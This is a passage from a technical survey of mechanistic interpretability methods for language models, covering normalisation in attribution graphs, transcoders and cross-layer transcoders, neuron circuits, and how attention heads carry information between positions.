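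| First entry | Denominator | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.236 | 1.342 | 0.447 | −0.447 | −1.342 |
| 30 | 15.09 | 1.988 | 0.066 | −0.066 | −0.199 |
| 30, old denominator | 2.236 | 13.42 | 0.447 | −0.447 | −1.342 |

The second output shrinks from 0.447 to 0.066, although the second input is still 1 and nothing connects it directly to the first input. It shrinks because the first input enters the denominator, which scales every output. The first output rises by less than half, even though its input is ten times larger. No output can exceed √d, which is 2 here.

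The derivative shows the same pattern:

∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/s) · (δᵢⱼ − xᵢxⱼ/|x|²)

Here δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, and |x|² is the sum of the squared entries. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (Zhang, Wang and Lin, 2026) derives this formula for queries and keys, but the algebra is the same for the residual stream. The first term connects each input to its own output. The second term comes from the denominator and connects every pair of non-zero entries.

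The denominator also makes gradient times activation useless. Doubling the whole vector doubles the denominator too, so the outputs stay the same and the attributions for any output always add up to zero. For the second output in the example, the second input gets 0.425 and the other three together get −0.425, even though the output is 0.447. Integrated gradients from zero don't solve the problem, because the output is the same everywhere on the path except at the very start, so the attributions depend on the tiny constant under the root.

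### Making the variance a node

Bushnaq and colleagues split the layer into two steps. The first computes the variance and appends it to the vector, and the second uses it to rescale the other entries. They excluded the variance from LIB's change of axes, so it remained a separate node in the graph.

Splitting normalisation into two steps replaces one dense layer with two simple ones. Each of GPT-2 Small's 768 features then needs four edges: one to itself in each step, one to the variance and one from it. That makes about 3,000 edges in total, instead of up to 590,000.

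The attributions also add up again. In the example, each input's contribution to the variance under integrated gradients is its square divided by four, which gives 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25. When the first entry rises to 30, it accounts for 99% of the variance. In the second step, the original output of 0.447 splits into 0.894 from the second input and −0.447 from the variance.

That ratio of two to minus one is the same for every output, so a reader can see from the node that a feature helped to shrink everything else, but not where the shrinking affected later computation. The node also creates a two-step path between every pair of features, so a path search will find that path whether or not it matters.

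### Why the first position dominates the variance

The unusually large vectors at the first position, which dominated the variance node in GPT-2's graph, also occur in newer models. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) studied "massive activations", extreme values in a few entries of the residual stream. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of vocabulary tokens produced them when placed first in the text, but rarely did so at later positions.

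The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention layer applies the same linear map to it on every prompt. According to Sun and colleagues, this pushes the token's vector towards a direction that one or two early MLP layers amplify enormously. Since layers only add to the residual stream, the large values persist until a layer near the end cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign.

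After normalisation, the large entries dominate the vector, as the 30 did in the example. Suppose two texts begin with different words, whose vectors are (3, 1, −1, −3) and (3, −2, 2, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.11, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. If the first entry of both rises to 30, the similarity becomes 0.98, and the next layer receives almost the same input for both words. Sun and colleagues found that the similarity between such tokens approached 1 in Llama 2 7B. A later section explains how attention heads use this nearly constant vector.

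The large denominator also weakens the edges of ordinary features at the first position. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 Medium's vector at this position grows to a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times that of other tokens. A feature with the same activation therefore contributes little more than a tenth as much there.

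In a graph averaged over many texts by root mean square, the edges into the variance node mostly reflect this one position per text. They give little information about what sets the variance at other positions.

### Freezing the denominator

Ameisen and colleagues treat each normalisation denominator as a constant, fixed at its value on the prompt, so attribution graphs have no variance node. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) does the same for an image generator with LayerNorm. It recomputes the mean, which is linear in the input, and freezes only the denominator.

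The derivative of each output is then 1/s with respect to the matching input and zero with respect to the others. On the original prompt, the frozen layer gives exactly the same outputs as the original layer, and the contributions sum to those outputs. The second output, 0.447, comes entirely from the second input.

The errors appear when someone changes a feature. In the last row of the table, freezing leaves the second output unchanged and raises the first to 13.42 instead of 1.988. Freezing thus exaggerates the change in the feature's own output and omits the effect on the others.

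Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this explains why, in their intervention tests, the frozen model often predicted the sizes of effects badly but predicted their directions better. For example, if a researcher adds a vector perpendicular to the residual stream and equally long, the stream's length grows by a factor of √2. The next layer then receives the added vector in the right direction, but at 71% of the size that the frozen model predicts. However, errors in the transcoders also build up from layer to layer, so the missing denominators may be only part of the explanation.

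Baroni and colleagues measured the error from freezing the denominator of the final normalisation layer in GPT-2 Small. They estimated each attention head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token with the denominator frozen, then subtracted the head's output and recomputed the denominator to get the true effect. Over 1,000 stretches of text, the average error was 49% of the average true effect. They tested only this one layer, whereas a path through a graph can cross many.

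In other experiments, the denominator mattered less or its effect was inconsistent. When researchers switch off the heads in GPT-2 Small that copy a name to the output, backup heads contribute more. Rescaling could explain this, since removing a head's output changes the denominator for everything that remains. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) repeated the test with frozen denominators and found that the backup heads kept 81% of their increase, so rescaling did not cause most of it. Freezing the denominators also changed the average contribution of the other heads, which fell slightly instead of staying almost the same.

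*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary and frozen denominators after deleting four very large entries from the inputs to attention layers. In a model with 340 million parameters, the deletion cut the score on SWDE, a test of extracting facts from web pages, from 30.5% to 2.3%. With frozen denominators, the score stayed at 29.7%, so nearly all the damage came from rescaling. On FDA, a similar test, freezing hardly helped, and in a larger model it lowered the average score. We therefore can't correct a frozen graph with a single factor.

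Some components act mainly through the normalisation denominator, so a graph that freezes it misses their main effect. GPT-2's last MLP contains "confidence neurons", which have large output weights but raise or lower all logits by about the same amount. An equal shift doesn't change the model's prediction, so the neurons' direct edges make them look irrelevant. But their output increases the final denominator, which shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model less confident. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages, the model's loss rose. The same change had no effect in a version of the model without normalisation.

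Freezing may also hide how models discard old information. Ameisen and colleagues report that in many models the length of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. An earlier conjecture is that this growth makes room for new information. A layer writes at a larger scale, and normalisation then shrinks the older contents, so the layer doesn't have to erase them. A frozen graph has no negative edge for this kind of suppression. The model would have to repeatedly amplify information that later layers still need, which could explain chains such as the seven Copenhagen features in the per-layer transcoder graph.

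### Removing the layer from the model

Another option is to remove the denominators from the model. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the standard deviation in each of GPT-2 Small's LayerNorm layers with a fixed average, which makes the layer linear. Replacing them all at once damaged the model irreparably, so Heimersheim disabled the layers gradually while fine-tuning the model on about 500 million tokens in total. The first position and the end-of-text token needed a separate, larger constant until late in the process.

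The final model had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, compared with 2.966 for a GPT-2 Small that had the same extra training but kept its normalisation. On the Pile, a more varied dataset, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that a gap of 0.05 is roughly the difference in loss between models with 117 million and 93 million parameters.

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They added a training penalty that keeps vector sizes similar across positions. The table shows how much the loss rose compared with whichever control had the lower loss, the original model or a fine-tuned copy with normalisation.

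| Model | OpenWebText | The Pile, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | +0.067 | +0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | +0.025 | +0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.014 | +0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | +0.025 | +0.025 |

The filter removes texts containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as control characters. On the unfiltered Pile, the average loss of GPT-2 XL rose to 130 because the model was extremely overconfident on a few texts. Its median loss was 1.09, slightly higher than the original's 1.01. Longer fine-tuning did not close the remaining gaps.

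Removing normalisation can raise the loss even less in a modified architecture. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed all 25 normalisation layers from a model that is the size of GPT-2 Small but uses different attention and activation functions, and its loss rose by only 0.0087. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a way to phase out normalisation during the original training. The final normalisation layer is the hardest to remove because it controls the scale of the model's output.

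Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm. It predicted text about as well as the RMSNorm version, and its largest activation was 153 rather than 3,818. DynamicTanh squashes each entry separately, so each input entry affects only the corresponding output entry, although the relationship is still nonlinear.

Removing normalisation makes direct contributions to the logits exact, so the 49% error in the test on attention heads drops to zero. But when Baroni and colleagues compared attribution patching with activation patching on 480 prompts that ask for the recipient of an object, the errors were about the same with and without normalisation. They conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinear parts of the model.

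The main drawback is that the graph then describes a different model. Without normalisation, GPT-2 Medium's confidence neurons lost their function, the model became more overconfident overall, and its vector at the first position stayed between about 300 and 500 in length instead of growing to 3,600. A graph of the altered model therefore can't show what the original used normalisation for. Heimersheim leaves open whether other findings would carry over to the original, and expects the most capable models to keep their normalisation layers.

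## Edges through MLP layers

A normalisation layer with a frozen denominator adds only one scaling factor per position to a graph. An MLP is much harder to handle because an edge that crosses it depends on all of its thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Researchers have mostly dealt with this by choosing different nodes, so that the nonlinear step falls inside a node instead of on an edge.

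### Why edges between SAE features are dense

Let s be an SAE feature in an MLP's input and t an SAE feature in its output. When s is active, it adds a multiple of its decoder vector dₛ to the vector that the MLP reads. Neuron k multiplies that vector by its input weights rₖ, applies the nonlinear function σ, and writes the result along its output weights wₖ. Feature t then reads the MLP's output through its encoder vector eₜ. Leaving out normalisation, the slope of t's input with respect to s is

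slope = Σₖ (eₜ · wₖ) · σ′(zₖ) · (rₖ · dₛ)

where zₖ is the neuron's input and σ′ is the slope of σ at that point. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP, so the sum has 3,072 terms. SAE directions typically overlap with a great many neurons, so the sum is rarely zero and almost every pair of features gets an edge.

The first and last factors are fixed weights, but σ′(zₖ) depends on everything else in the neuron's input. Suppose only two neurons connect s to t, both use ReLU, and the fixed factors multiply to +1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second. The slope is then +1 on a text that activates only the first neuron, −1 on a text that activates only the second, and 0 on a text that activates both. The same two features can therefore have a positive edge, a negative edge or no edge, depending on the text.

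Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one text might show that this feature activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames activate the later feature too, or whether Polish surnames activate it on every text. Averaging over many texts gives a more general number, but it doesn't describe the connection on any particular text.

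### Sparse feature circuits

*Sparse Feature Circuits* allows edges to change with the text and keeps the graph small by selecting its nodes first. It trains SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model. Each SAE has 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. The SAEs' reconstruction errors, which account for 1 to 15% of the variance, become error nodes.

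Their main test was subject–verb agreement. For a pair of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", they estimated how much the model's preference between "is" and "are" would change if a node took its value from the other input. They used integrated gradients with ten steps, because a single gradient underestimated the effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. They kept only the nodes with large effects, estimated the edges between them, and removed the weak edges.

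Each circuit was evaluated by setting every node outside it to its average value and measuring how much of the model's preference remained. Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of it, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to preserve half.

This comparison favours the SAE features in two ways. First, an error node holds everything the SAE missed in a whole vector, so it can carry far more information than one neuron. The researchers acknowledged this, and found that removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Second, they used "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation vector, including coordinates that no nonlinear function acts on individually. That choice can make a circuit about 100 times larger, as the comparison of MLP neurons with MLP outputs in Llama 3.1 8B showed.

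Raising the threshold until 86 nodes remained gave a circuit small enough to label by hand. It preserved only 21% of the model's performance but showed a plausible algorithm for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundary of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. The edges describe these sentences, and the same features could be connected differently on other inputs.

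### How a transcoder fixes the weight

A transcoder replaces the MLP with a wider layer in which few units are active. In the version that Dunefsky and colleagues trained, the feature activations z and the output are

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

where x is the MLP's input. Each row of W_enc is the encoder vector of one feature, and each column of W_dec is its decoder vector. The training loss is

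‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term makes the transcoder imitate the MLP, and the second keeps most activations at zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse imitation.

The nonlinear function now acts inside each feature. A feature writes its decoder vector into the residual stream, and a feature in a later layer reads the stream through its encoder vector. If both are at the same position, the direct edge between them is

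edge from s to t = zₛ · (dₛ · eₜ)

The edge varies with the prompt only through the activation zₛ, because the dot product is fixed. If the dot product is 0.4, the edge is 2 when s has an activation of 5 and 0.4 when s has an activation of 1. Unlike the SAE edge in the two-neuron example, it can't change sign. Any influence through an MLP in between is indirect, because it has to pass through that layer's own features.

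Dunefsky and colleagues also used the weights to connect features directly to tokens. They multiplied a feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to see how strongly each token would activate the feature. For one feature in GPT-2 Small's first MLP, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all parts of European surnames, so the researchers could guess the feature's role without looking at any text.

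SAE features also have fixed connections to tokens, because the direct route through the residual stream bypasses the MLPs. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used these connections to find the output tokens that each feature promotes. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group of tokens. Liu and Deng then switched off samples of such features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In 88 to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer and model, this changed the logit of the feature's top token more than switching off a feature of the same size without a coherent group. The remaining features may still matter to the computation, but a reader needs their edges to other features to see how, because a list of tokens doesn't show it.

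Transcoders have simpler edges, and their features were about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which was which, and could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. On models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also matched or beat SAEs in the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy.

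### Writing to many layers at once

With a separate transcoder for each layer, a graph often contains chains of nearly identical features, such as the seven Copenhagen features described earlier. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to shorten them. Each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. The activations at layer ℓ and the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output are

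a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

JumpReLU outputs zero below a learned threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The training loss adds up the squared reconstruction errors of all layers and a sparsity penalty:

λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The sum runs over all features, ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of feature i's concatenated decoder vectors, and c is a constant. Since tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty mainly limits how many features are active. Including ‖dᵢ‖ ensures that the penalty can't be lowered just by shrinking the CLT's activations and enlarging its decoders to compensate.

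An edge adds up everything that the source writes before the target reads:

edge from s to t = aₛ · Σ_ℓ dₛ(ℓ) · J(ℓ) · eₜ

Here ℓ runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's. J(ℓ) is the linear map from the residual stream at the source's position in layer ℓ to the residual stream at the target. It combines the residual connections with the frozen attention heads and normalisation denominators. If the two features share a position and we ignore attention and normalisation, J(ℓ) is the identity and the edge is again an activation times a fixed dot product.

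For example, suppose three successive MLPs each add one unit of "Copenhagen" to the stream because the previous layers already contain it. Per-layer transcoders need at least one Copenhagen feature in each layer, and a reader has to follow the chain of features. A single CLT feature in the first of these layers can write one unit to each of the three outputs, and a later feature receives all three units through one edge. The CLT also avoids broken chains, in which a per-layer transcoder lacks the feature needed to continue the path.

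For a prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 in the graph built with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 3.7 in the graph built with per-layer transcoders. Each version had 10 million features in total. The average is taken over paths from the token embeddings to the output logits, weighted by their influence.

The extra decoders make CLTs take a lot of compute to train. A CLT has about half as many decoder vectors per feature as the model has layers, so the number of parameters grows quickly with depth. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours to train on one H100 GPU. They found that CLTs did as well as per-layer transcoders or better with the same training compute, because CLTs needed fewer features to reach a given quality.

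### What the dictionary misses

The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. For an 18-layer research model, a CLT with 10 million features had an error of about 11.5%. When Ameisen and colleagues ran that model with its MLPs replaced by the CLT, it chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. They had excluded easy prompts, on which the original model was more than 80% confident, and small errors also accumulate from layer to layer.

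An attribution graph needs a closer match, so the researchers measure the error at each layer and position on the prompt:

error(ℓ) = y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)

They add this error vector back as a constant and represent it by an error node. The node's outgoing edges have the same form as a feature's, with the error vector in place of the activation times the decoder vector. With the errors included and the attention patterns and normalisation denominators frozen, the replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly on that prompt. The edges into an active feature then add up to its activation.

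Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced backwards ends when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for password-stealing malware, written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it, and the graph contained the refusal features at the start of the reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request. The CLT probably reconstructed these tokens badly because they were so unlike its training text.

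Adding the error back also doesn't make the replacement model respond as the original does when someone alters a feature, because the added error stays constant while the true error would change.

### Virtual weights and interference

The fixed part of a CLT edge is a virtual weight. For source feature i and target feature j, it is

Vᵢⱼ = (Σ_ℓ dᵢ(ℓ)) · eⱼ

with the same range of layers as before. Interference makes most of these weights too noisy to use directly.

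A rough calculation shows why. Two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.03. If 10 million source features had random unit vectors, nearly 8,000 of them would overlap with a given target by more than 0.1, and the largest overlap would be around 0.16. A meaningful connection with a weight of 0.1 would then rank below thousands of accidental ones. Real features are not random, so these figures are only a rough guide.

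Ameisen and colleagues measured how often connected features are active together in the 18-layer model. They sampled 1,000 features that appear in addition graphs, calculated all their virtual weights, and checked about 150 million tokens to see which pairs were active together. Most of the smallest weights joined features that were never active together, but so did a significant share of the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile. Some of these pairs may be active together in other text, but the result suggests that even a very large virtual weight can be interference.

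Averaging over a dataset, as described earlier, filters out many of these weights. Writing aᵢ and aⱼ for the activations and E for the average, the simpler version, called expected residual attribution, is

ERAᵢⱼ = E[aᵢ, counted only where aⱼ > 0] · Vᵢⱼ

The variant that favours strong target activations is called target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERAᵢⱼ = (E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]) · Vᵢⱼ

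The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by the target's activation. The table applies the formula to four invented sources of a "say a game name" feature.

| Source | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 |
| An unrelated topic, never active with the target | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| A common feature, active on most text | 0.02 | 40 | 0.8 |
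| A feature that always suppresses the target | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The unrelated topic correctly drops out, but so does the suppressing feature, and the common feature scores almost as high as chess. A weaker suppressor, which only reduces the target's activation, would still get a negative score.

Losing the strongest suppressors is a serious gap because some behaviour depends on a feature staying off. Ameisen and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and answerable questions suppress "can't answer" features. To identify the "can't answer" features, they compared prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", and examined features active on at least one prompt of each pair. This works when a researcher already suspects what is missing, but searching through tens of millions of inactive features would need another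 method.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Restricting the graph to a narrow task also reduces interference. Ameisen and colleagues studied two-digit addition by running all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with both numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activation on a grid with one cell per prompt. A feature that responds to the sum appears as a diagonal line, and one that responds to last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots.

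For "calc: 36+59=", the graph starts with features for the numbers, their last digits and their approximate sizes. Three main paths lead from these features to the answer. In the first, the "_6" and "_9" features, where the underscore stands for any preceding digits, activate "_6 + _9" features, which then activate features for a sum ending in 5. The other two paths estimate the size of the sum with low and moderate precision, and lead to features for a sum near 92. Together, the paths determine the answer, 95, because it is the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

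The "_6 + _9" features work like entries in a lookup table. They are necessary because a transcoder feature, like an ordinary neuron, applies its nonlinear function to a sum of inputs. Suppose a feature could detect "sum = 5" directly from the two numbers. Its input for x + y would be f(x) + g(y), plus a constant, and it would have to be positive for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

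If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which have different sums.

A lookup feature avoids this by detecting one combination. For example, it might receive 1 from "_6", 1 from "_9" and −1.5 from a constant, so its input is positive only if both digits are present. A later feature can add up the lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and other pairs whose sum ends in 5. The virtual weights contain these connections. After the researchers restricted the graph to features active on at least 10 of the addition prompts, they could interpret most of its edges. This general graph resembled the one for 36 + 59.

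One test of the paths set groups of features to the negative of their original activation. Reversing "_6" suppressed the whole last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The tens digit was unchanged, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. The same reasoning fails for "_9", where 6 + 6 would suggest 92 but the model answered 91. Reversing the low-precision size features suppressed the size estimate and left the last-digit path alone. The experiments support the separation into paths more strongly than any exact rule for combining them.

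Nikankin and colleagues had already described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", based on a study of neurons. The CLT graph shows how the heuristics feed into one another. Its nodes are easy to misread, though. Before they had the grids, Ameisen and colleagues mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because of the text that followed it in the examples. Most features outside arithmetic have no check as complete as the grids.

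### Training for sparse connections

Transcoder training penalises active features but not the connections between them, so a sparse set of nodes can still have dense edges. Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, penalised the connections directly. They trained one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, with an additional penalty on the slopes between the two sets of features. These are the slopes in the sum over neurons at the start of this section. The method keeps the original MLP, and the penalty favours features whose connections through it are mostly close to zero.

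Farnik and colleagues obtained much sparser connections than ordinary SAEs give, while preserving the model's performance about as well. They also found that the MLP was approximately linear between these features, which makes a slope a reasonable summary of a connection. The connections were sparser in trained models than in the same models with random weights, so the penalty seems to pick up structure the model has learned. Unlike a transcoder, the method doesn't make the edges independent of the prompt.

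A more radical approach is to train the language model itself with few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others, and then removed the parts of the model that a given task did not need. The remaining circuits were small, and their neurons often corresponded to natural concepts.

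Sparser weights made these models easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improved the trade-off, but the work had not scaled beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. The approach mainly explains models built for the purpose, although there are preliminary results on using sparse models to explain existing ones.

### Neurons as nodes

An ordinary MLP without gating already has the fixed weights that make transcoder edges simple. Each neuron reads from one direction and writes to another, so the direct edge between neurons in different layers is the source's activation times the fixed dot product of its write direction and the target's read direction. A transcoder has the same structure with more units, fewer of which are active. If neurons are sparse enough, a graph can use them directly, without a trained dictionary or error nodes.

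Gated MLPs complicate this. A neuron in such a layer computes SiLU(g · x) · (u · x), where g and u are two sets of input weights, and SiLU(z) is z times a number p between 0 and 1. Under the rules of relevance patching, which fix p and halve the gradient of a product, the neuron effectively reads the stream through the vector

½ p [(u · x) g + (g · x) u]

This vector changes with the prompt. If g · x = 2 and u · x = 3, it is about 1.3g + 0.9u. If u · x is −3 instead, it becomes −1.3g + 0.9u, so an input along g lowers the activation instead of raising it. The output side is simpler. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream.

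Arora and colleagues tested neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B on the agreement task from *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated the circuits on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and replacing them with their average activations removed nearly all of it. Circuits of SAE features needed a similar number of nodes. In the smaller Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues found that 18 neurons and one attention head carried most of the information about the subject's number.

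These results conflict with the earlier finding by Ameisen and colleagues that transcoders clearly beat neurons. Arora and colleagues point out that the earlier comparison kept only neurons above an activation threshold, instead of selecting from all neurons by attribution. A neuron with a modest activation can still have a large effect on the output, so the comparison may have underestimated neurons.

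Arora and colleagues also went beyond agreement, which is a simple task, and reproduced a graph that Anthropic researchers had made with a CLT. They asked an instruction-tuned Llama model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. The 23 fell into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched those in the Anthropic graph, which came from a different model. Changing the activations in five of the groups changed the model's answer as expected, but changing those in the "state" group did not change the top answer.

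The researchers also altered a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 similar questions, which usually changed the top answer from the capital to the state. However, they had to exclude 12 neurons by hand before tracing, and they concede that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

The neuron studies published in October and November 2026 suggest changes to how researchers draw such graphs. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main function. Since a negative activation reverses the direction of the neuron's output, a graph should label the two signs separately, as Arora and colleagues do. The neuron that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts shows that a label should describe a neuron's output as well as its inputs.

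Edges can also help define the nodes. Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activations by the neurons that cause them and the later neurons that use its output. Most neurons had only one group, or had one that accounted for most of their effect. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. Researchers might therefore be able to merge neurons from different layers that have similar output vectors, which would shorten neuron graphs in roughly the way a CLT shortens transcoder graphs.

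The main difficulty with neuron graphs is still the number of nodes. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. A graph of only the strongest few could be readable but miss most of the ways the model recalls the fact. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest expert neurons in each layer for every token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, while Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active CLT features per token. These figures are not directly comparable, because the models differ and the CLT leaves a substantial part of the computation to error nodes. But inneratom-ai found that larger models need more neurons per token, so good methods for grouping nodes will probably become even more important as models grow.

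## What attention heads carry from one position to another

In the example prompt, attention heads carry information about "Sally" to the last "Aunt". The size of a single head's contribution is the product of three numbers. In a deep model, however, information can take a huge number of routes through the heads, so researchers have had to change the graph to find out which heads an edge depends on.

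### One head with a frozen pattern

When its attention pattern is frozen, a head is linear, so doubling a source feature's activation doubles that feature's contribution through the head. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) detaches the attention patterns from the gradient computation but leaves the value and output weights attached. One backward pass from a target feature then gives all its incoming edges, including those that cross positions.

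Leaving out normalisation, the part of an edge that runs through head h is

edge through h = aₛ · A_h · (eₜ · O_h V_h dₛ)

Here aₛ is the source's activation, and A_h is the attention weight the head gives to the source's position. V_h and O_h are the head's value and output matrices. dₛ is the direction the source writes, and eₜ is the direction the target reads. The term in brackets is the match between what the OV circuit writes and what the target reads.

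With a "Sally" feature activation of 2, an attention weight of 0.6 and a match of 0.5, the edge is 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so their contributions add up. The table shows four invented heads that carry information from "Sally" to the last "Aunt".

| Head | Attention to "Sally" | OV match | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
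| C | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The whole edge is 0.8. Head C attends to "Sally" more than any other head does, but it contributes nothing to the edge because its OV circuit moves some other part of the vector. Attention patterns alone therefore don't show which heads matter to an edge.

The OV circuit can also transform a feature as it moves it. Given the French for "The opposite of 'small' is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "grand", and the graph for this prompt has edges from "small" features to "large" features. Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads carries these edges. This fits an earlier hypothesis that some heads invert the meaning of what they move.

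Freezing attention patterns can make an important word look irrelevant. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by a bracket and the letter N, and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, "National" has almost no influence on the answer. The researchers suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where heads attend, and a graph that holds attention patterns constant has no edges for such changes.

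### Too many routes between distant layers

A transcoder graph often connects features that are many layers apart. Between them, information can pass through one head, stay in the residual stream for a few layers, and then pass through another head. Ameisen and colleagues write such an edge as a sum over all paths. At each layer, a path either follows the residual connection, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through a head, which multiplies the vector by an attention weight and an OV matrix.

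With 12 heads per layer, there are 13 options at each layer (one of the heads or none), so five layers allow 13⁵ = 371,293 sequences. Only 61 of these use at most one head. A sequence with two heads can also take seven different routes through the text, ignoring punctuation, because the intermediate position can be "Sally" itself, any of the five words that follow, or the last "Aunt".

The total edge is still cheap to compute, because the backward pass adds up all the paths without listing them. The hard part is dividing the total among the heads. Suppose a signal of 1 passes through two layers at one position, where a head in the first layer adds 20% to it and a head in the second adds 30%. The result is

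1.2 × 1.3 = 1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.06

The 0.06 passed through both heads, so it can't be attributed to either one alone. With five layers of 12 heads each, all but 61 of the terms pass through more than one head. Many of these are probably tiny, and Kamath and colleagues suggest that a search algorithm might pick out the important ones. Cross-layer transcoders don't remove the problem, since their edges also span many layers.

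### Adding nodes at every attention layer

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues described three ways to avoid long sequences of heads. Each adds nodes between heads, so that a route through two heads becomes two separate edges. The nodes can come from SAEs on the attention outputs, multi-token transcoders, or SAEs on the residual stream at every layer.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) joined the outputs of all heads in a layer end to end and trained a single SAE on the resulting vector. Each feature's decoder vector therefore has one slice per head. The norm of a slice, as a share of the sum of all the slices' norms, indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. With attention patterns frozen, the researchers could also divide a feature's activation on a particular text among heads and source positions.

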